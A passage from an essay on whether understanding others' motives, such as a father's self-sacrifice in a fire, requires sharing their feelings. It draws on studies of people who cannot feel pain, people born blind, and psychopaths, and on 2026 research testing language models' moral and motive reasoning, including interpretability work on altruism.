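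The text is also a biased sample of motives. A eulogy for Victor would probably say that he loved his child, and very few people publish accounts of risking their lives to avoid embarrassment. A model could therefore learn to attribute almost every rescue to love. It might usually be right, but it would be worse at spotting the exceptions.

Whose writing a model learns from also matters. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. A model trained mostly on American writing might explain a rescue in Delhi as an American journalist would, and American readers probably wouldn't notice anything wrong.

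## People who lack the feeling they are asked to understand

Some people, like language models, have to learn about a common human experience from what others say about it. People born unable to feel pain hear all their lives that burns hurt, and people born blind hear about colors. This is a natural experiment, because chance has created a difference that researchers could not ethically create. If understanding an experience requires being able to have it, these people should make mistakes about it that others don't.

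An observer who lacks a feeling could misjudge what someone else feels, or could judge it correctly but care less. Only misjudgment would support the claim that understanding a motive requires sharing it.

### People who have never felt pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare condition in which the nerve fibers that carry pain signals do not work properly. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested how well people with the condition judge other people's pain. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, the 12 patients did not grimace or pull away when researchers pricked and pinched them or exposed their skin to temperatures of 0 and 50 °C.

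The patients first rated how much various situations would hurt other people, from 1 to 10, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings did not differ from those of a comparison group, and they were about as likely to see pain in a person's face. But they did worse with video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which they could not see the victim's face or hear any cries. They tended to rate the pain lower, their ratings varied more, and the clips upset them less.

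The patients could judge the pain of the dentist's drill but not of the gymnast's fall, possibly because they had often heard people complain about how much drilling hurts but had probably never heard anyone describe a fall from a high bar. If so, part of their knowledge was limited to cases they had heard about. But the study did not test this, and it may be harder to spot what would hurt in a video than in a written description.

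The patients' concern for others seems to have been intact, since they scored about as high as the comparison group on a questionnaire about how strongly they feel other people's emotions. These scores were closely linked to judgments of pain, but only among the patients. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people who feel no pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they have enough empathy to make up for this. With 12 patients, we can't tell whether empathy made them better judges or whether, for example, the more empathetic ones had asked more people what pain is like.

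Some people with the condition do find it a handicap. In Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a book excerpt, a man who has never felt pain says he struggles to show empathy to people in pain: "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself."

A woman with this condition would know that a father who came out of a fire with burned hands was in terrible pain, and that he must have wanted something very badly to keep going. If she saw only a silent video of him from behind, she might underestimate his pain. She could correct the mistake by seeing his face or asking him.

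The condition also helps test simulation theory. When most people see someone in pain, brain areas associated with pain become active, which looks like evidence that they are simulating it. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later study in which Danziger's team scanned 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. Two of these areas, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, also became active in the patients, although they had no pain of their own to re-create. Danziger's team suggested that these areas may respond to how distressing the sight is.

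*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out that the brains of patients who have never felt pain may have developed unusually, so they may tell us little about other people. The study found that when hypnosis dulled people's own pain, their brains responded less to pain in others. Both findings could be right. Most people may rely partly on their own capacity for pain when they see someone hurt, while people who have never had it manage in another way.

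### What people born blind know about color

The 17th-century philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand color. As Kim (2019) recounts, he argued that a blind man might learn to call marigolds yellow but think the word referred to their texture.

Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University tested this idea by comparing 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*). Only half of the blind participants said that a banana is commonly yellow, while nearly all of the sighted ones did (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). But both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably be the same color, and that two books were less likely to be.

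The researchers also invented an island with objects that nobody could have heard of, such as green gems called "Enly" that the islanders use for power. They asked participants how likely it was that the next object of each kind would have the same color. Blind and sighted participants reasoned in similar ways, and they also gave similar explanations for the colors of real objects. About half of each group said that objects like stop signs have their colors by convention, and about a quarter said that the color makes them easier to see.

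In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of color better than it conveys arbitrary color facts. Locke expected roughly the reverse. The blind participants were also the reverse of the insurer with a table of rescue rates, since they lacked some color facts but could handle cases that no table covers.

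A later study from the same group, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), compared blind people with a language model. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. For half of the objects, many colors serve a purpose. A fairy tale book is colorful to appeal to children, for example, but an instruction manual doesn't need to be.

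The researchers compared each person's answers with the average answers of a sighted group. On a scale where 1 means two sets of answers rank the objects identically and 0 means they are unrelated, sighted people averaged 0.72 and blind people averaged 0.59. Both groups gave more colors to objects for which color is useful. One blind participant explained that colors in a fairy tale book "grab a kid's attention".

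A text-only version of GPT-4, now an old model, scored about 0.5 when compared with either group. It also gave more colors to the objects that benefit from them. When the researchers asked about the instruction manual, it referred to the manuals "I've seen", though it had never seen anything. It presumably picked up this phrasing from sighted writers, and a model could just as easily write "I'd have done the same for my daughter." Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 had learned why objects have the colors they do or was relying on its large memory of text.

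Blind people's knowledge does have gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions a study in which sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows but blind participants did not. In another, most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

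These studies are good evidence that conversation can teach people a great deal about an experience they can't have. They aren't evidence about concern, because a person can know a banana's color without caring about the banana. The comparison with motives is also imperfect. Blind participants often worked out an object's color from what its maker wanted, and they already knew what it is to want something. We can't assume the same of an observer trying to understand the father in the fire, because what the father wanted is what the observer has to understand.

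### Mothers and women without children

A 2010 study by the psychologist Sara Hodges and her colleagues comes closer to the case of the childless friend. The researchers recorded videos of 20 women who had recently become mothers, then showed the videos to 60 other women. A third of these viewers had also just had their first child, a third were pregnant with their first, and the rest had never been mothers.

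Viewers whose experience was closer to that of the women in the videos expressed more concern for them. When the women read the viewers' responses, they felt that these viewers had more empathy. But the viewers who were mothers were no more accurate about what the women were thinking and feeling, and they tended to project their own experiences onto the women. With only 20 viewers in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage in accuracy. Still, L. A. Paul's idea that having a child teaches a parent something others can't know might lead us to expect a large one.

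The viewers without children may have relied on common knowledge about new mothers. In *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, 161 people tried to work out what new mothers were thinking. Their guesses were more accurate when they fit the stereotype of a new mother, especially if the mother's actual thoughts fit it too. A language model has access to the same stereotypes.

Shared experience might even make it harder to understand what someone feels. *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020) reports four studies with 803 participants in total. In the first, 207 people watched young women talk about upsetting experiences, such as a fight with a parent or signs that a partner was cheating. The participants rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the woman's own. Participants who had been through something similar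 were less accurate, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The same pattern appeared in the other three studies, two of which used different videos. The last study suggests that this was partly because people who had been through something similar were more upset by the video.

In the first study, similar experience and the instructions participants received together explained only about 10% of the differences in accuracy. The women also rated their own emotions about a year after the recording, so a viewer who had lived through the same thing might have noticed a feeling the speaker had since forgotten. But a study by Yoona Kang, described in the magazine Mindful, also found that people who had shared a speaker's experience were worse at judging the speaker's emotions and remembering details of the story.

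Someone who has lost a child in a fire would probably care as much as anyone about what happened to the father in Maryland, but she might be a poor judge of what he felt because her own memories would keep intruding.

### Imagining and asking

People who lack the relevant experience are often told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this advice in 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking*. They told some participants to take another person's perspective, then measured how well participants predicted that person's thoughts or feelings. Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* reports that the instruction did not make people more accurate. Israelashvili and colleagues report that in several emotion recognition tests, it only made people take longer.

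In *Be Mindwise*, Epley recommends "getting" a perspective instead, by asking the other person and listening to the answer. Imagination draws only on what the observer already knows, so the friend could picture the staircase for an hour without learning where the father thought his daughter was.

These experiments show that deliberately trying to imagine someone's feelings is a poor substitute for information about them. That is somewhat encouraging for an observer that can't imagine feelings at all but has read a lot of what people say about theirs. The experiments don't refute simulation theory, because the participants who received no instruction may have been simulating the other person anyway, in which case telling the rest to do it would add very little.

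### Psychopaths and moral rules

People with psychopathy can usually tell what others want but seem not to care. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, describes a man called Dan, who had a successful career in the media and struck people as lively and entertaining. When Dan was in high school, his best friend died of leukemia. At the funeral he noticed that he felt nothing, and that night he realized that he wouldn't miss his parents either if they died.

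Dan lacked concern, and he may also have misread the other mourners. He recalled that everyone else at the funeral was crying and "feeling sorry for themselves". Some of them may have been, but most were presumably crying for their friend. If Dan heard about the fire, he might make the same mistake and assume that the father went in to spare himself the guilt. One remark from one man is weak evidence, but we would expect this kind of error if understanding a motive required sharing it.

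Most of the research concerns moral rules. Children learn that talking in class is wrong because it breaks a rule, while hitting another child would be wrong even without one. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair and his colleagues reported that psychopaths do not properly distinguish conventional rules, like the one against talking, from moral rules, like the one against hitting. Blair thought that other people's distress normally stops us from hurting them, and that this mechanism doesn't work in psychopaths. He believed that without it they never develop the emotions that make harming someone seem different from breaking a classroom rule.

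Later studies cast doubt on this. According to *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths* (Tovar-Bohórquez, 2026), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found in 2010 that psychopaths can tell the two kinds of rule apart and make judgments that seem appropriate, but don't reliably act on them. Tovar-Bohórquez groups a 2012 study by Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl with this one. On this view, psychopaths know right from wrong but lack the motivation to do what is right.

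Critics reply that psychopaths only repeat what they have heard. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine accept that psychopaths can state moral norms but deny that these statements are genuine moral judgments, because psychopaths lack the right emotions. Tovar-Bohórquez argues that many of psychopaths' judgments are strategic, based on knowing what other people approve of, and that we should infer a psychopath's real moral judgments mainly from how he typically behaves.

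A prisoner who wants to be released has a reason to say what a psychologist hopes to hear. But behavior is an unreliable guide to belief, since many people think an affair is wrong and have one anyway. A more informative test would give psychopaths unfamiliar cases whose answers they can't have memorized, like the three rescues that only someone who understands "selfless" could tell apart.

### Denham's rule book for pictures

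Denham uses psychopathy to defend the philosopher Iris Murdoch's view that people need loving attention to others to see what morality requires, and that anyone who sees it is drawn to act on it. If Murdoch is right, someone who isn't moved by other people's suffering will also be worse at judging right and wrong.

Denham compares moral judgment to looking at a painting. Most of us see a bowl of fruit in the lines and colors straight away. Some people with brain damage can't, but they could in principle use a rule book that lists the shapes of common objects as positions on a grid. They would conclude that the painting shows a bowl of fruit without seeing one in it. The book would have to be very long to cover more than a few standard pictures.

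Denham thinks that psychopaths have problems with both moral thinking and moral motivation, and that this supports Murdoch's view that the two depend on each other. But even if psychopaths have both problems, a third factor could cause them. And if the later studies are right that psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones, their moral thinking may not be impaired enough to support her argument.

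Her argument is also about judging what is right, which is a different task from understanding why someone acted. Tovar-Bohórquez cites several studies in which psychopaths could work out what other people believe and intend. A psychopath could be hopeless at judging whether the father should have gone in, and still know that he wanted his daughter to live and would have stayed outside if she had been on the lawn. Dan's remark suggests that he might sometimes get such things wrong, but not that he always would.

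### Are AI systems like psychopaths?

Newspapers often compare AI systems to psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, takes the comparison seriously but limits it to AI agents that pursue goals people have given them and psychopaths who are calculating rather than impulsive. She argues that both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still work out how to achieve their goals. She does not claim they are alike in other ways. For example, psychopaths are conscious, and she sees insufficient evidence that AI is.

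Nerantzi begins with Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with many criminal convictions, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model could describe itself in almost the same way. Nerantzi takes Abbott to mean that he can parrot emotional language without genuine moral understanding. But Abbott also claimed, perhaps wrongly, to understand these emotions. He wrote that he could imagine feeling them and therefore knew what they were.

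Nerantzi also says that to understand what it means to harm someone, "one must have experiential knowledge of pain". The patients in Danziger's studies are a problem for this claim, because they have never felt physical pain yet know what hurts other people and can recognize pain in their faces. Nerantzi cites a study that linked psychopaths' high tolerance for pain to their indifference to other people's pain, but Danziger's patients, who feel far less pain than any psychopath, showed normal levels of empathy. So being unable to feel pain does not by itself make people callous.

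The comparison with psychopaths may also mislead us because a language model might lack compassion without having desires of its own. Dan had such desires, and other people were useful to him or in his way. This gave him a motive to lie about what he felt, and perhaps a reason to pay little attention to what they felt. Whether a system that understands sacrifice would care enough to act on that understanding is a separate question.

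### What all these people still have

All of these people can feel something. Jarrett suggests that the patients who feel no pain may draw on grief or on the hurt of being left out, which involve some of the same brain areas as physical pain. People born blind have touch and hearing, and have wanted things to look nice for somebody else. The women without children have loved other people. Even Dan presumably knew what it was like to want something and not get it.

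The evidence therefore counts against the claim that an observer must have felt a particular feeling to understand it. It can't show that an observer could understand one without having any feelings at all, because no group of people has ever lived that way. A language model may have no feelings. GPT-4 has no senses, yet its guesses about colors matched sighted people's only slightly less well than blind people's guesses did. But a system can get the colors of a fairy tale book roughly right without knowing what it is for something to matter to someone.

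## How well language models explain other people's motives

A language model can correctly say that the father in Maryland went back in because he loved his child, even if it is only continuing the story the way such stories usually go. Researchers who test AI systems on moral questions face the same difficulty. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which requires giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand."

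A language model's moral competence is hard to establish because of what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes this as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The paper adds that "moral competence" could also be reserved for agents capable of concern for others, in which case current models would have none. But that would settle by definition whether understanding people requires caring about them.

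The distinction also applies to explaining why the father went in. A model that explains motives competently bases its answer on the facts that bear on the motive, such as where the father thought his child was.

Haas and colleagues propose tests that a model should fail if it is only imitating understanding. Language models have in effect memorized the internet, including the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so researchers need new questions designed so that a model can't answer them just by predicting what people want to hear. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Researchers should also ask each question in several formats, because models have sometimes given one answer to a multiple-choice question and the opposite answer when the same question asked for a short open reply.

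The tests should also vary the facts. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model's judgment should reflect that difference, but it should not change if the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. May does not believe any current system has moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

### Changing one word about the fire

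The same method works for motives. Suppose we give a model a story in which a house is on fire and a father is standing on the lawn. A neighbor leans out of an upstairs window across the street and shouts, "I can see your daughter! She's by the bed." We ask the model what the father will do and why, and then we change the neighbor's last word.

| Where the neighbor sees the girl | Observer who only knows that parents rescue children from fires | Observer who comprehends the motive |
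|---|---|---|
| By the bed | He goes in to save her | He goes in to save her |
| By the closet | He goes in to save her | He goes in to save her |
| By the mailbox | He goes in to save her | He stays outside, because she is safe |

Both changes replace a single word, but only the change to "mailbox" gives the father a reason to stay where he is. A model that has memorized the usual story will still predict that he goes in. A model can also fail by changing its answer when "bed" becomes "closet." Researchers need both tests because a model that never changes its answer will always pass the closet test, and one that changes its answer at random will sometimes pass the mailbox test.

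It is hard to say in advance which facts are irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting a dilemma so that exactly one morally irrelevant detail changes, such as the weather (from sunny to rainy) or the time of day (from morning to evening). These changes are harmless in a story about a lie, but heavy rain could slow a fire, and a child is more likely to be asleep upstairs in the evening. Even the day of the week would matter if the girl spent every Monday at her mother's. We have to know what the father is trying to do before we can tell that a detail makes no difference to him.

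The mailbox test shows whether a model keeps track of what the father believes, but not whether it can identify what he ultimately wants, because a father who only feared the guilt of losing her would also stay on the lawn. To test that, researchers could add a fact that bears on his motive but probably wouldn't change what he does. Suppose he is running for mayor and a television crew is filming the fire. Most fathers would go in with or without the cameras, but we would suspect a little more that this one wanted people to see him do it. A good answer should treat that motive as slightly more likely without claiming that he went in for votes.

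Researchers can also check how a model responds to facts that come in degrees. If they raise the father's stated risk of dying in steps from 1% to 90%, the model's estimate of how likely he is to go in may fall slowly or all at once, but it should not alternately rise and fall. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, applied a similar requirement to the choices that nine models made when they acted as agents themselves. The models mostly met it, but rewording a scenario without changing any relevant fact could shift how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a particular action by 99 percentage points.

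### Reasons that may not be the real reasons

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one examined the models' verdicts, such as whether an act was wrong, which is a simpler matter than why someone acted. Of the 69 papers, 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, often the judgments of people recruited online. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and none investigated whether the verdicts were based on those justifications.

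A model can justify its answer well with reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached that answer. Similarly, a voter may choose a candidate for his height and then explain the choice convincingly by talking about taxes. Changing the facts can also test whether a stated reason affected the answer. If a model says that the father will go into the house because his daughter is by the bed, but still predicts that he will go in when she is outside by the mailbox, then her being in the bedroom was not the reason for its answer.

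Snoswell and colleagues also object to treating a group's judgments as the correct answers, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would rather test whether a model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are ones a reasonable person might make.

This objection is weaker for motives. People may never agree on whether the father should have gone in, but there is a fact about what he wanted. Researchers can't look that fact up, so they often compare a model's explanation with other people's guesses. A model that disagrees with those people might be right.

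The survey also found that nearly every test gives the model a tidy story in which almost every detail matters. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the remaining 1%. Someone who wanted to know why the father went back in would have to start with a long and confused set of facts, including what the neighbors were wearing and how old the wiring was. They would also have to notice what information was missing, and only three of the 69 papers tested whether models could do that.

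### Finding what matters in a cluttered story

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tried to test the part of moral reasoning that other studies leave out. It gave moral problems to six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The models had to list the features of each problem that mattered, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information that would help. Members of the public did the same tasks. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one from each pair.

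The first experiment used problems from published collections. None of the models did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four of them. The second experiment used 12 new stories with irrelevant details mixed in and morally loaded words removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were worse than the public at picking out the relevant features, while the other three models did about as well. Once the features had been identified, none of the six was significantly worse than the public at giving reasons or drawing a conclusion.

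The gap was not enormous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for picking out what mattered, 0.35 below the public on a scale that expresses the odds of winning a comparison. Its chance of beating the public's answer was therefore

1 / (1 + e^0.35) ≈ 0.41

so people would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. The human answers also had an advantage, because several people responded to each story and the researchers entered only the best response. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so either ordinary people are very good at this or the judges did not reward the things philosophers are good at.

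It is also unclear why the models did worse in the second experiment, because its stories were both new and cluttered with irrelevant details. The models might have relied on their memory of the published problems, or the details might have distracted them. An experiment that added clutter to the old problems and removed it from the new ones could separate these explanations.

Four of the models were better than the public at identifying missing information in the first experiment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash had a notable advantage in the second. For the Maryland fire, the most useful question would be whether anyone had told the father that his child was already out. A model could list a dozen other questions and look thorough, but leave out that one.

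A later study by an overlapping group had more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 short moral cases, then added an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat conversation as noise. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise, and used software to measure how similar the two lists were in meaning. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

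This method needs no human judges and covers far more cases than the earlier experiments, but it uses only half of the altered-fact test. A model that listed "a child's life is at stake" for every house fire, even when the child was standing by the mailbox, would be perfectly stable. Based on earlier comparisons with people, the researchers assume that models do well on the clean cases. Their result is good evidence that clutter alone doesn't change these models' explanations, but it provides little evidence about whether the models respond when a relevant fact changes.

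### Telling selfish people apart

Someone who understands motives should also know that people can be selfish in different ways. A vain man might run into a burning house if the whole street were watching, but stay outside if he were alone. A calculating man might not care who was watching, but go in to save a child whose parents were rich.

In a paper in the journal *Ethics & Behavior*, a team led by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli tested whether models can simulate such differences. This account comes from *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, published in Beautiful Minds, a newsletter by a psychologist who helped develop one of the scales the team used. The researchers compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. They measured "dark" traits, such as narcissism and Machiavellianism, and "light" ones, such as faith in humanity. They also measured how far each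 respondent's moral choices depended on consequences, moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing.

People with darker traits gave less weight to moral norms, and people with lighter traits gave them more. When the researchers told the models to play people with these traits, the models' choices differed in the same direction. But the models' dark characters ignored moral norms almost completely, which no real person in the study did. The models also made narcissists, Machiavellians, psychopaths and sadists respond in almost the same way, although the researchers had explained how these types differ. The light characters were equally hard to tell apart.

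The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because people who score high on a narcissism questionnaire are usually fairly ordinary, whereas the models were told to be narcissists. People given the same instructions might exaggerate too. The instructions do less to excuse the fact that the four dark characters were interchangeable. A model that can explain how a vain man differs from a calculating one should be able to make them act differently, and these models mostly could not. However, GPT-4.1 is no longer current, and playing a character may be harder than explaining one.

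People often condemn an act that breaks a taboo even when it harms nobody, such as eating a pet that has died, and these judgments seem to come straight from feeling. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 judged such acts much as people do, though a little more leniently. As with people, how wrong the models said an act was depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how much harm they saw in it.

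The researchers conclude that the structure of intuitive moral judgment can emerge from language alone. If so, a model without feelings could give answers that look as though a feeling had shaped them, so such answers don't show that a model feels anything. But psychologists have used stories of this kind for decades, and the models were probably trained on text about them, so newly invented taboos would make a better test.

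### Why a whistleblower reports a colleague

None of these studies tests whether a model understands self-sacrifice itself, because none includes a question about why someone risked their life for another person. The two closest studies concern a whistleblower, who may at least be risking his career.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The physician either says nothing or reports the fraud to his clinic, to the authorities or to a newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and possible motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average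 ratings when the physician reported the fraud minus the average ratings when he stayed silent, with the group of 125 people as the comparison.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wanted to do his duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to benefit himself | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
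| Wanted to harm or humiliate someone | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models agreed that someone who reports fraud has a better character than someone who ignores it. But people did not think the whistleblower was any more eager to help others, and they suspected him of more malice. All five models thought he was more eager to help, and none became as suspicious as people did. Researchers would have missed this disagreement if they had asked only about character. In four of the models, suspecting malice also affected judgments of his character less than it did in people.

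More recent models show the same tendency. In October 2026, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 for *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. All four rated a physician who reported the fraud higher than people did on concern for others, by between 0.59 and 1.59 points, and lower on selfishness and hostility. Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model from Google, showed much the same pattern. But it rated a physician who stayed silent lower than people did on duty and concern for others, so it was not simply rating everyone favorably.

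These differences show that a model's explanation of an act is a poor guide to the explanation people would give, even when the model and people agree about whether the act was good. They don't prove that the models are wrong. The physician is fictional, so nobody can check what he wanted, and the people in the study may have been too cynical.

### When the story supplies a grudge

Wu and Shi also ran a test very close to the altered-fact test, using a similar story about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained his behavior in their own words. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story.

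Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people said Stephan wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues, depending on whether and where he reported them. At most 1% of Gemma's completions gave such a motive. When Wu and Shi added one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. As a control, they replaced the grudge with an equally long sentence about Stephan moving an armchair in his apartment, and the share stayed between 0% and 7%.

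Gemma therefore responded strongly to a fact that bears on the motive and hardly at all to one that doesn't. The story about the physician gave similar results. Adding a grudge raised Gemma's ratings of his hostility and lowered its ratings of his sense of duty and his wish to help. Adding that he and his colleague were rivals for a job raised its ratings of his self-interest. An observer who had learned only to associate reporting fraud with virtue would not have adjusted this way.

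But revenge is such a familiar plot that a slightly longer record could link grudges to revenge without any grasp of what Stephan wanted. A more revealing test would keep the grudge in the story but make it irrelevant. Suppose Stephan reports the misleading advice before he finds out who gave it. He still resents his colleagues, but he can't have reported the advice to get back at them. A model that relies on the familiar plot, rather than on what Stephan knew, would probably still mention revenge.

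We also don't know whether Gemma reacted to the grudge as people would, because no people read that version. The grudge may have changed Gemma's answers too much. Almost none expressed suspicion without it, but more than half did with it, often settling on a malicious motive. Many people seem to assume that a stranger might have mixed motives even when nobody has mentioned any.

Wu and Dreher could not tell why models are so charitable. They suggest that the training text, the later training that makes models helpful, and the way models interpret prompts and use rating scales might each contribute. If the training text is responsible, models may be just as charitable about rescuers, since eulogies rarely mention fear of guilt as a motive.

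Wu and Shi compare this charity to an earlier finding that language models assume people are more rational than they are. A model with this assumption would probably overestimate the love of a father like Owen, who went in only because he underestimated the risk.

If a woman asks a chatbot why her brother went back into a burning house, the answer may depend heavily on which details she mentions. If she describes only the fire and a child inside, she will probably hear that he acted out of love. If she adds that he had been drinking or had quarreled with his wife that evening, the explanation could change a great deal, and she would have no easy way to tell whether the new fact deserved so much weight.

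## What is found inside language models

Suppose a model passed every test described so far. It predicted that the father would stay on the lawn when his daughter was by the mailbox, and it rated his motives as slightly more suspect when he was running for mayor. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood him, because they think right answers can never prove understanding.

### The Chinese room

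John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him pieces of paper with Chinese characters, and he uses the rules to match their shapes to other characters, which he passes back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. If they send in the story of the fire and ask why the father went back, they get a moving answer about a parent's love, but the man doesn't know the story is about a fire. Searle thought a computer is in the same position, since it also handles symbols by their shape alone. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

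Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system. The man and the book together might understand Chinese, just as a brain can even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the story was about. Other critics would put the program in a robot, so that its symbol for fire has some connection to fires. Searle thought the robot's cameras would only send the man more symbols.

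The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the story persuades us by making us imagine something far too simple. A book that could be used to answer every follow-up question about the father would have to include a way to track what he believed and wanted, and a man might need centuries to work through it by hand. We can't really picture this, so we shouldn't trust our feeling that nothing in the room understands.

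Searle also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighborhood. A simulated calculator, however, gives real sums. Much of the dispute is about whether a simulation of understanding would actually understand, as a simulated calculator actually adds.

Dennett warned that clever behavior can be "competence without comprehension". When a fox comes near its chicks, a plover may flutter away as if it had a broken wing, and the fox follows it. The bird has a good reason to take this risk for its young, but it need not know the reason. A model's sympathetic explanation of the fire might be like the plover's display. However, Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists only of many competences working together. In his view, a system that could do everything an understanding person can do would not be missing anything else needed for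 understanding.

If Searle is right, nothing researchers find inside a model can show that it understands, because it will still be a program. But most people who distrust a model's answers suspect that it produces them by a shortcut, such as Block's look-up tables, and researchers can investigate that by looking inside.

### Finding a feature and changing it

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list, called internal features.

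The simplest method is to compare averages. Suppose that each list had only two numbers, and that they averaged (3, 1) for stories about loving people and (1, 2) for other stories. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction, v = (2, −1). Researchers can measure how strongly a new text activates this direction. They can also push the model along it while it works:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activity at that moment and α sets the strength of the push. If h is (2, 2) and α is 0.5, the new activity is (3, 1.5), and the rest of the model computes from those values. This is called steering. A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction.

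Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate program that learns to rebuild each list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Because it can use only a few patterns at a time, many patterns end up with a recognizable meaning, such as sadness. Researchers work out a pattern's meaning from the texts that activate it, or from the words it makes the model more likely to write next.

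A feature can be active at the right moments without affecting the model's answer, so researchers change the feature and see whether the answer changes too. Besides steering, they can remove the feature or use activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while copying in the feature's value from another.

### Llama gives away money

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these tools on Llama-3.1-8B. They had the model play the Dictator Game, in which a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Economists often treat the gift as a measure of altruism, because a purely selfish player would give nothing. People give about 28% on average.

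The researchers told the model either "You are a generous decision maker" or "You are a selfish decision maker" in otherwise identical prompts. Without either adjective, the model gave away 46.4%. "Generous" raised this to 49.1%, and "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. About nine-tenths of the difference between the two prompts therefore comes from the selfish one, so the features behind that difference may have more to do with playing a selfish character than with altruism.

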